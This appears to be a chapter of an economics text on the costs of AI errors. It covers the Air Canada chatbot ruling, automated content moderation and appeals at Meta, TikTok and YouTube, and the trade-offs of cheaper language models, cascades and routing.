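A chatbot can also give a wrong answer that the customer believes. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, did not allow claims after travel.

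Moffatt got a clear answer, did not ask for a person and left satisfied, so the conversation was a success by most measures and would have counted as both resolved and contained (handled without a human agent).

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88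 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling made the airline bear all of Moffatt's loss, but most people in that position would not sue. Suppose a company's chatbot holds a million conversations a year, and one in a thousand gives wrong advice that costs the customer $650. The total harm is $650,000. If one in a hundred of those customers brings a claim and wins $812, the company pays about $8,000, little more than 1 per cent of the total. A $50,000 review that corrected the chatbot's answers would save customers far more than it cost, but the company would lose about $42,000 by paying for it.

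If each of the ten claims also costs the company $5,000 in staff and lawyers' time, on top of the award, its bill rises to about $58,000 and the review pays for itself. The review costs the same however many conversations a company handles, so a larger company has more reason to pay for it. A company with a tenth of the conversations would face one claim, costing about $5,800, and would skip a review that could prevent $65,000 of harm to its customers.

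Neither company has much reason to give up its chatbot. The larger one saves $7 per conversation, or $7 million a year, which is more than ten times the harm from the wrong advice, so it would still save money if it paid for all of that harm. Small awards that few customers claim therefore have little effect on whether a company automates, but they can determine whether it corrects the chatbot's wrong answers.

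## How many mistakes do platforms accept in automated content moderation?

Social media platforms run automated checks on almost everything people post, and many people notice them only when a post disappears. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of them, and about one removal in ten was a mistake. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, the company counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or roughly 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

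Meta also points out that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. Both figures can be right because Meta removes only a small share of posts. Someone who posts once a day can expect to go years without losing a post by mistake, but if a post is removed, there is about a one-in-ten chance that it broke no rule.

### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

A platform can remove a post that its rules allow, or leave up one that they forbid. A program called a *classifier* gives each post a score, its estimate of the probability that the post breaks the rules. The platform removes every post that scores above a threshold. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen to a million posts, of which 5,000 break the rules.

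| Remove posts scoring above | Violations removed | Violations left up | Allowed posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 3,200 | 1,800 | 70 | 2% |
| 50% | 4,100 | 900 | 410 | 9% |
| 10% | 4,600 | 400 | 2,110 | 31% |

Lowering the threshold catches more violations and removes more innocent posts. The right setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a post breaks the rules, M the loss from leaving up a post that does, and W the loss from removing one that does not. Removing the post is better when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × W, so the best threshold is

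W / (W + M)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as leaving up a violation, a platform should remove posts that are more than 50 per cent likely to break its rules. If leaving up a violation is nine times as bad, as it might be for a terrorist video, the threshold should be 10 per cent. The number of posts does not affect the threshold, so a large platform has no more reason than a small one to accept either kind of mistake.

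A platform that considers only its own losses may choose a different threshold. Suppose each mistake does $1 of harm. The platform bears 10 cents of that when it leaves up a violation, because advertisers complain, but only 1 cent when it wrongly removes a post. It will set its threshold at about 9 per cent instead of 50, and remove around five times as many innocent posts. If nobody complains about violations, it will set its threshold above 50 per cent and leave more of them up.

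Meta changed its thresholds in January 2025. It kept searching for illegal and very harmful content but began to rely more on users' reports for less serious violations, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and mistakes fell by half. TechRound reports that bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of viewed content to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that even small increases can be noticeable at Facebook's size. If people view 10 billion posts a day, an extra 0.01 per cent is a million more daily views of bullying. Whether halving the mistakes justified this increase depends on W and M, which Meta has not published.

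### Why an accurate classifier removes so many innocent posts

Suppose a classifier correctly judges 99 per cent of posts that break the rules and 99 per cent of posts that follow them. If 5,000 of a million posts break the rules, it removes 4,950 of them. It also removes 1 per cent of the other 995,000, which is 9,950 posts, so about two-thirds of its removals are wrong. To match Meta's rate of one wrong removal in ten, it would have to leave up about 99.94 per cent of the posts that follow the rules.

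TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5 per cent of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. A system that wrongly removed 1 per cent of the videos that follow the rules would take down roughly 350 million of them a quarter, twice as many videos as TikTok removes in total. TikTok later reinstated 8.4 million of the videos it removed, or 4.8 per cent.

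Platforms reduce both kinds of mistake by sending doubtful posts to human reviewers. In the example, 3,440 posts in every million score between 10 and 90 per cent. At TikTok's volume, that would be 120 million posts to review each quarter. If one person can review 500 posts a day, the platform would need about 4,000 reviewers.

Language models are now taking over content moderation reviews from people. Suppose a person costs 20 cents a review and a model costs 1 cent. The platform then saves 19 cents a review, or about $23 million a quarter. If each mistake does $5 of harm and the platform bears a tenth of it, the platform could gain from using the model as long as it makes fewer than 38 more mistakes per hundred reviews than a person does. If everyone's losses are counted, the savings exceed the harm only when the model makes fewer than four more mistakes per hundred.

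### YouTube in 2020

YouTube unintentionally tested something like this in March 2020, when the pandemic led it to send many of its reviewers home. Before then, its software flagged videos and people usually decided whether to remove them. With fewer reviewers, YouTube let the software remove more videos without human review. It published the results in its reports.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
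|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

People appealed just under 3 per cent of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Assuming YouTube's usual removals and appeals continued as before, the extra removals led to 159,000 appeals, about three-quarters of which succeeded. The extra removals were therefore probably much less accurate than the usual ones.

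These figures do not isolate the effect of replacing human reviewers, because YouTube lowered its threshold for removal at the same time. YouTube said it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled. People may also have uploaded different kinds of video during lockdown. YouTube usually did not count an unreviewed removal as a strike against the person's channel, which limited the damage from each mistake. It later brought back more reviewers, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

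### What automation does better

YouTube accepted those mistakes because the alternative was to leave more harmful videos up for longer. If a violent video gets 1,000 views an hour, a program that removes it within a minute prevents almost all the harm, while a more accurate human reviewer who gets to it a day later removes it after 24,000 views. Business Cafe reports that TikTok took down 93.4 per cent of flagged content within 24 hours of posting.

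Some kinds of automation also get more useful with scale. Facebook uses software that recognises copies of images, videos and text already identified as violations. Once a person has judged the original, the software can remove a million copies without anyone reviewing them.

That last benefit is important to moderators. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, said the job involved watching terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Harm to moderators is a drawback of human review, although what a platform pays its contractors may not reflect it.

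### Meta in 2026

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. These contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while its earlier systems had covered about 80 languages.

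In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would switch to AI only where AI had consistently performed better than existing methods. People would still make the final decision on appeals against account bans. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, welcomed the possible benefits, including better moderation in less widely used languages. But they warned that AI still struggled with sarcasm and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

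In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human reviews and would replace 90 per cent by the end of the year. Accounts of the report differ on what the 90 per cent refers to. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) refers to staff in its headline but to tasks in its text. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) describes nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain content types, and *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (The Decoder) also limits the figure to some kinds of content. *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (MediaPost, 2026) refers to human review requests. So the 90 per cent is a share of reviews and applies only to some content.

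The number of jobs could fall by less than the number of reviews, because the remaining reviews are likely to be the hardest. If each review in the last tenth takes four times as long as each of the others, that tenth makes up about 31 per cent of the original work. The Financial Times' sources expected the change to save billions of dollars and said Meta wanted the money for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said its aim was better quality.

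*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases the New York Times reported in July of people who lost their accounts by mistake. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, then rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

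Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are little evidence of whether the newer models are better or worse. They do show how much harm a single mistake can do, since the Hansons could have lost their business.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the automated tools often missed nuance, especially outside English (bdnews24.com, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Employees also said that mistakes had become harder to correct. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that one told the Guardian that even someone who knew a person at Meta would struggle to reach anybody able to help.

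The same Guardian report included a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate of recorded takedowns rose sixfold, but this is weak evidence that mistakes increased, because the group records only the cases it learns about and may have learned about more of them as the issue got more attention. Meta closes millions of accounts a month, so a few hundred cases cannot show how many of the other closures are mistakes.

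### What can "13 per cent fewer mistakes" hide?

Meta has answered these criticisms by reporting that, in its latest tests, its newer systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 do not. On the simplest reading of Meta's claim, the AI would remove 990 posts that break the rules and 87 posts that follow them, so the share of wrong removals would fall from 10 per cent to about 8. If the AI is also cheaper, Meta faces no trade-off and should use it.

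Meta's published figures are consistent with a small improvement. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, compared with "more than" 90 and 87 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity also fell, from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and Meta credits language models for the drop.

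That second improvement may partly reflect a change in measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said in March that the company had started using AI to help measure how common violations were, and that its next reports would reflect this. An earlier change in how reviewers labelled samples had seemed to raise nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent, a shift about as large as the second improvement. If similar models both remove posts and measure the violations that remain, they could miss the same violations in both tasks.

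An average can also improve while some users get worse service. Suppose people make mistakes in 10 per cent of reviews in every language. A model makes mistakes in 8 per cent of reviews in the main languages, which account for nine-tenths of all reviews, and in 15 per cent of reviews in smaller languages. The model's average is 8.7 per cent, so it makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall but 50 per cent more in the smaller languages. Meta and its employees could therefore both be right. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* adds that a system that handles a language poorly can remove too much and leave too much up at the same time.

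An overall accuracy rate can also hide frequent mistakes in less common kinds of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If 92 per cent of 300 million spam removals were correct but only half of 10 million violence removals were, about 91 per cent of all these removals would still be correct. Meta recognises this and counts mistakes in the two categories separately.

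The average also weights every mistake equally. Suppose people make 1,000 mistakes, ten of which close a business and cost $10,000 each, while the rest cost $5 each. The total harm is about $105,000. A model that makes only 870 mistakes but closes 15 businesses does about $154,000 of harm.

To test the claim, Meta could give people and models the same randomly chosen posts, including posts that neither had flagged. Experts would then judge the decisions without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Meta already uses part of this method. Its *Precision* (2025) describes how people label samples of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. Meta would need to report both kinds of mistake for each language and type of violation, and count lost posts separately from lost accounts. Human reviewers would also have to keep checking a small random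 share of posts after the switch, because people who want to evade a filter change their behaviour once they learn how it works.

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10 to 11 per cent takes about 14,750 labels for each method, according to the formula given earlier. Covering 24 languages and ten types of violation would take about 7 million labels. At $1 each, they would cost $7 million, which is small compared with a saving of billions of dollars but could exceed a small platform's whole moderation budget. Meta could probably get most of the benefit by looking only for rises to 13 per cent, which would cut the cost to about $850,000.

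Even then, a test before launch would not catch every fault. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. If removals were otherwise wrong at the previous quarter's rate, that one bug would have caused over half a million extra mistakes a day.

### TikTok's moderators

TikTok has also been replacing moderators. It had 5,807 in the EU in December 2024, down from 6,354 in its previous report, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds more in London. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them with automated detection. That share was 87 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. If TikTok counted removals the same way in both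 quarters, the number of videos it removed by other means fell from about 23 million to under 6 million in half a year.

The 97 per cent is a share of the videos TikTok removed, so it does not count violations that the company missed. If TikTok dismissed all its moderators and stopped catching the violations they used to find, the figure would rise to 100 per cent.

TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 per cent accuracy for its automated systems in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items in the EU. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems handled 93.8 per cent of about 112 million removals, and that 97.6 per cent of those automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. On these figures, the share of mistakes tripled and their number rose from about 220,000 to 2.5 million. But TikTok counted comments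 for the first time in the second half and may have measured accuracy differently, so the two reports are not enough to show that its moderation got worse.

### Appeals are checks that users help pay for

By appealing, users identify decisions for a platform to review, so the platform doesn't have to search for them itself. The best data come from reports that large platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, before the switch to newer models. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and similar items in the EU, 81 per cent of them automatically. Users appealed 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items.

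| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 15% | 46% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| All removals | 81% | 9% | 35% |

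(Some of these appeals concern removals from before January 2025, so the percentages are approximate.)

Appeals are an efficient way to find mistakes. If one removal in ten is wrong, as Meta estimates worldwide, checking 100 at random would find about ten mistakes. Facebook restored 35 of every 100 removals that users appealed. If each appeal took five minutes, users spent about 188,000 hours on the 2.25 million appeals, worth $3.4 million at the $18 an hour that the online shop pays its staff.

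But appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices and thinks worth contesting. If 10 per cent of Facebook's removals in the EU were wrong, it made 2.4 million mistakes and corrected about a third of them on appeal. The cybersecurity row is the most worrying. Hardly anyone appealed, but almost everyone who did succeeded, so there may be many more mistakes among the uncontested removals.

People appeal more often when they lose an account, at least if the account is real. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in those six months and restored fewer than 1 per cent of them after appeals. Nearly all the closures were for what Meta calls account integrity, which includes fake accounts. Excluding closures for account integrity and fraud, Facebook closed about 2.1 million accounts and restored 262,000, or one in eight.

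Reversals also vary by language. Facebook later restored 23.1 per cent of the posts that its automated systems removed in Italian, 10.7 per cent in English and 5.9 per cent in Slovenian. The lower rate in Slovenian could mean that Facebook makes fewer mistakes in that language or that it corrects fewer of them. Meta warns that some restored posts had not been removed by mistake, and that some mistaken removals are not reversed. Across all automated actions on Facebook and Instagram, the reversal rate was 4.1 per cent, lower than for any single EU language. The overall figure must therefore include many actions that the language figures leave out, perhaps including those against accounts.

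Across all platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act and won 30 per cent of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed nearly 3,000 decisions in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 52 per cent of removals and 63 per cent of decisions to leave a post up. For posts that users had reported as hate speech, it overturned 70 per cent of decisions to leave them up.

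These rates do not mean that platforms are wrong more than half the time, because the people who take a case this far are a tiny minority and tend to have strong cases. The centre received about 12,400 eligible disputes in a year, while Facebook received more than 2 million appeals in six months. The average case took 65 days, by which time few people would still care about most posts, and the centre's decisions are not binding.

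### When a machine decides the appeal

Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide an appeal on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. This speed helps users whose posts are restored, but it also suggests that nobody spends long on a typical appeal. Meta does not say how many appeals a person reads.

If a platform uses similar models to remove posts and to decide appeals, both may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 100 of their owners appeal. A careful human reviewer might restore 90 of those posts, while a second model that makes most of the same mistakes as the first might restore only 30. The platform would then have wrongly told the other 70 people twice that they had broken a rule.

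The platform would also find it harder to tell if something was wrong. Meta tracks how often people appeal and how often they succeed, and its engineers may investigate a system when those numbers look abnormal. In this example, the success rate would fall from 90 to 30 per cent, which would look like an improvement in the first model. A platform that automatically rejected every appeal would appear to make no mistakes. Appeals are a useful measure of accuracy only if somebody independent decides at least a random sample of them.

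Appeals also provide training data. According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. If people decide fewer appeals, later models will have fewer recent examples to learn from, while slang and scams keep changing.

Outside review could make up for some of this, but it works worst for account suspensions, where mistakes do the most harm. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms rarely supplied the posts that had led to the suspensions. It overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. When a platform sends nothing, the centre rules in the user's favour by default, but the platform does not have to restore the account.

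## When does it pay to run a cheaper language model?

Once a company has replaced a person with a language model, it can save again by switching to a cheaper one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumers sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Saving a tenth of a cent on each message would come to more than $900 million a year.

Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. When Zellinger and Thomson tested six models for *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* in June 2025, OpenAI charged $8 per million output tokens for both GPT-4.1 and o3, and the hosting company Fireworks charged 88 cents for Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model. At $8 per million, a 500-token answer costs 0.4 cents. But o3 and Qwen3 are *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, and 10,000 tokens of working would add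 8 cents at o3's price.

Providers and their customers have five main ways to cut these costs:

| Method | How it saves money | How it can cost quality |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Does less calculation for each token | Fails more often on hard questions |
| Quantisation | Stores the model's numbers less precisely, so they need less memory | Rounding changes some answers |
| Router | Sends each query to the cheapest model that seems able to handle it | A hard query that looks easy gets a weak answer |
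| Cascade | Tries a small model first and passes on only the queries it is unsure about | Confident mistakes go straight to the user |
| Shorter reasoning | Limits how much working the model writes | The model may stop before it finds its own mistake |

### What does quantisation change?

A model with 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) needs 140 gigabytes of memory to store them at 16 bits each. At 4 bits each, it needs 35 gigabytes, so it fits on fewer chips.

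Quantised models often lose little accuracy. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. One 8-bit format lost no measurable accuracy and another lost 1 to 3 per cent. Storing only the weights at 4 bits did about as well as using 8 bits throughout. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reached similar conclusions for reasoning models, but found serious risks at lower precision. Quantised models also did not write longer answers, which would have used up some of the saving.

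Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found that compressed models with almost the same accuracy as the originals got different questions wrong. If 3 per cent of answers go from right to wrong and another 3 per cent go from wrong to right, the error rate stays the same, but the new mistakes may do more harm than the old ones.

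Compressing a model can also make it less safe. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) found that 4-bit models stayed about as trustworthy as the originals on a range of tests, while 3-bit models became much less so. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that several common quantisation methods could weaken a model's safety training, and proposed a way to repair most of the damage. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this damage. If one query in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none, so a provider has to test dangerous requests separately.

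### What is a wrong answer worth?

Zellinger and Thomson's method puts everything a buyer cares about into dollars. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost of a query is

C + λT + Lp + Aa

Zellinger and Thomson define a model's *reward* as −(C + λT + Lp + Aa), and the best model is the one with the highest reward. C is the price of the tokens, T is the time the user waits, and λ is the price of each second of waiting. L is the price of an error, and p is the error rate. A is the price of an *abstention*, when the model declines to answer, and a is the abstention rate.

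The price of error is the most that the organisation using a model would pay to avoid one mistake. One estimate for medical diagnosis is based on malpractice claims. A doctor faces a claim about once in 100,000 diagnoses, roughly two-thirds of claims involve a real error, and perhaps one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. That makes one claim for every 1,500 errors. At $500,000 a claim, each error costs an average of $333, although the same source also gives a rounder figure of about $1,000.

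This estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is closer to the hospital's share of the loss (φL) than to the whole loss. If a wrong diagnosis caused $10,000 of harm on average, the hospital would bear about 3 per cent of it.

When nobody minds waiting, the better model is worth paying for if its extra price is less than the cost of the errors it prevents. Suppose a small model costs 0.1 cents a query and errs 20 per cent of the time, while a reasoning model costs 2 cents and errs 5 per cent of the time. The reasoning model costs 1.9 cents more per query and prevents 15 errors per hundred queries, so it is worth paying for if an error costs more than about 13 cents.

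Zellinger and Thomson compared three reasoning models with three others on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query but made far fewer mistakes. According to the abstract and conclusion, they were the better choice once an error cost more than 1 cent, not counting waiting time. The experiment section, which compares the groups' averages, puts the threshold at 20 cents, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The difference hardly matters for most work, because if an employee on $18 an hour spends five minutes redoing a task, the mistake has already cost $1.50.

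Zellinger and Thomson advise firms that automate meaningful human work to use the most powerful model available, because its price is small compared with the cost of mistakes.

### When is the cheaper model better?

The advice changes when a user is waiting for the answer. Suppose the reasoning model takes a minute longer and the user's time is worth 50 cents a minute. The extra cost per query rises from 1.9 cents to 51.9 cents, and the reasoning model is worth using only if an error costs more than about $3.50. If the user's time is worth $10 a minute, the threshold rises to about $67. Zellinger and Thomson found the same pattern, but for time worth $10 a minute, their introduction gives a threshold of $10 and their results section gives $100.

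Some customers pay for speed. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan, the only one of its Pro plans to include a faster version of its GPT-6 Astra model (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). But speed doesn't matter for a job that runs overnight.

The benchmark also favours expensive models because its questions are hard. On routine queries, a small model may be almost as accurate as a large one. If the small model errs on 1.0 per cent of queries and the large one on 0.9 per cent, the large model prevents one error per thousand queries. At an extra 1.9 cents per query, preventing that error costs $19, so the large model is worth using only when an error costs more than that. The online shop, where a wrong reply costs $10, should then use the small model.

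There are other reasons not to treat the published thresholds as exact. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, and both the models and the prices are now old. The threshold falls if token prices drop and accuracy stays the same, and it rises if small models catch up on accuracy.

### Can a small model tell when it is wrong?

A cascade seems to avoid the choice between a small and a large model, because it adds the cost of the large model only when the small model's confidence is low. Zellinger and Thomson measured confidence by asking each small model whether its own answer was correct and taking the probability it gave to "yes". They sent queries below a chosen confidence level to Qwen3, the large model.

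When waiting was free, sending every query straight to Qwen3 usually worked better than using a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. Cascades did better when time was valuable, because they answered most queries quickly. The error cost above which Qwen3 usually worked better rose to $10 when time was worth 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when time was worth $10 a minute.

One cascade, which started with Llama 3.1 405B, beat Qwen3 in most cases, even when each error cost $10,000. Llama was a poor model on its own but unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. The next table shows why that matters, using invented figures for the two models from the earlier example. It assumes that the small model always passes on 30 per cent of queries. Those queries include four-fifths of the errors the large model would make if it answered every query, except when the small model chooses them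 at random.

| What the small model passes on | Cost per query | Error rate | Cascade is better if an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the large model answers everything | 2.0 cents | 5% | – |
| Queries chosen at random | 0.7 cents | 15.5% | Less than 12 cents |
| Three-quarters of its own errors | 0.7 cents | 9% | Less than 33 cents |
| All of its own errors | 0.7 cents | 4% | Any amount |

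In the bottom row, the cascade makes fewer errors than the large model alone, because the small model keeps some queries that the large one would have got wrong. A buyer choosing a small model for a cascade should therefore test how well it judges its own answers as well as how often it is right. (Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have flattered it. Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was limited, because the grader could see the correct answer.)

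Newer results are more favourable to cascades. *System Switch* (2026) describes ReDAct, a system in which a small model acted in two simulated environments, one with household tasks and one with grid puzzles, and passed about 15 per cent of its decisions to a large model. The system did as well as the large model alone, but these tasks are very different from most paid work.

The last step in a cascade can also be a person. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), Zellinger and Thomson treated unusually long reasoning as a sign that a question was too hard for the model. Passing 7.5 per cent of hard mathematics questions to a human expert cut Qwen3's error rate from 3 per cent to below 1 per cent. If the expert charges $5 a question, this adds 37.5 cents to the average cost of a query, so the expert is worth paying for once an error costs about $19.

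### Paying for "I don't know"

A system can also leave its hardest queries unanswered. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, asked whether the small models in a cascade should be able to do this, or only the last one. In their design, a small model passes a query on when its confidence is low and declines it immediately when its confidence is very low. This works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so the small model can predict when paying for the large one would be a waste, although the same overlap makes a second model a poor checker.

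Letting small models decline to answer early cut costs by 13.0 per cent and errors by 5.0 per cent on average across six sets of questions, but the share of questions left unanswered rose by 4.1 percentage points. The overall score, which combines all three measures, improved by only 2.2 per cent, and it got worse on one set of trivia questions.

Whether this saves money depends on what happens to the unanswered queries. For every thousand queries, the system made about seven fewer errors and left 41 more unanswered. If a query costs 2 cents, the firm saves $2.60 on computing. If a person then handles each of the 41 for $1, an error must cost more than about $5.50 for the firm to come out ahead. Zellinger and colleagues used models from the GPT-4o generation, so the rates will have changed, but a firm can repeat the calculation with its own rates.

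### When the provider chooses the model

A company that pays by the token can choose its own model and measure the errors. Someone who uses a chatbot for free or for a flat monthly fee leaves much of that choice to the provider. The provider pays for every extra token without earning more, while the user bears most of the harm from a wrong answer and may never notice the error.

OpenAI's GPT-5, launched in August 2025, had a router that chose between faster models and a reasoning model. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, said the router could lower costs by sending users to mini versions of the models. It could also improve quality, because more than 99 per cent of free users had never used a reasoning model.

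The launch went badly. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) that the router probably sent parts of the same query to different models, but could not confirm this. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and brought back the older GPT-4o for Pro users. It also let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

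In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, to the reasoning model. They got the faster model unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the purpose was "to maximize choice", while Gizmodo called the change a way to cut costs. OpenAI's reason is not very convincing, since it said in its announcement that users could "still" choose reasoning, which suggests that they could before. OpenAI has not published how much it saved.

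Suppose free users send 15 billion messages a week, and the router would have sent one in 20 to a reasoning model at an extra cost of 1 cent per message. Using the cheaper model for those messages would save $7.5 million a week, or $390 million a year. But if the reasoning model would have prevented an error in one of every ten of those messages, and each error costs the user $1, users would lose $75 million a week. They could avoid that loss by choosing "Thinking" for hard questions, but people often don't know which of their questions are hard.

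In 2026, OpenAI restored some control over switching. It said that users with access to the setting could turn automatic switching on or off with GPT-5.5. It can still be hard to find out which model is answering. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna, but in early December, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.6 Luna for those plans and described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Paying users can also get a different model from the one they picked. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 with medium reasoning.

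A provider can change how much a model reasons without changing the model's name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two thinking settings for GPT-5.2, saying that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which people chose to get more thinking, and did not restore it until 4 February.

### Anthropic's bugs and its trade-offs

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of falls in quality. In the first, which covered August and early September 2025, it blamed three infrastructure bugs. Willison (2025) quotes the company: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." InfoQ (2025) notes that users pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the bugs came from attempts to save money.

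The later account is more relevant to costs. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Less waiting and lower token use | 4 March to 7 April | Users preferred better answers |
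| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | Cheaper and faster to resume a session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every turn instead of once |
| Instruction to keep replies short | Less wordy answers | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

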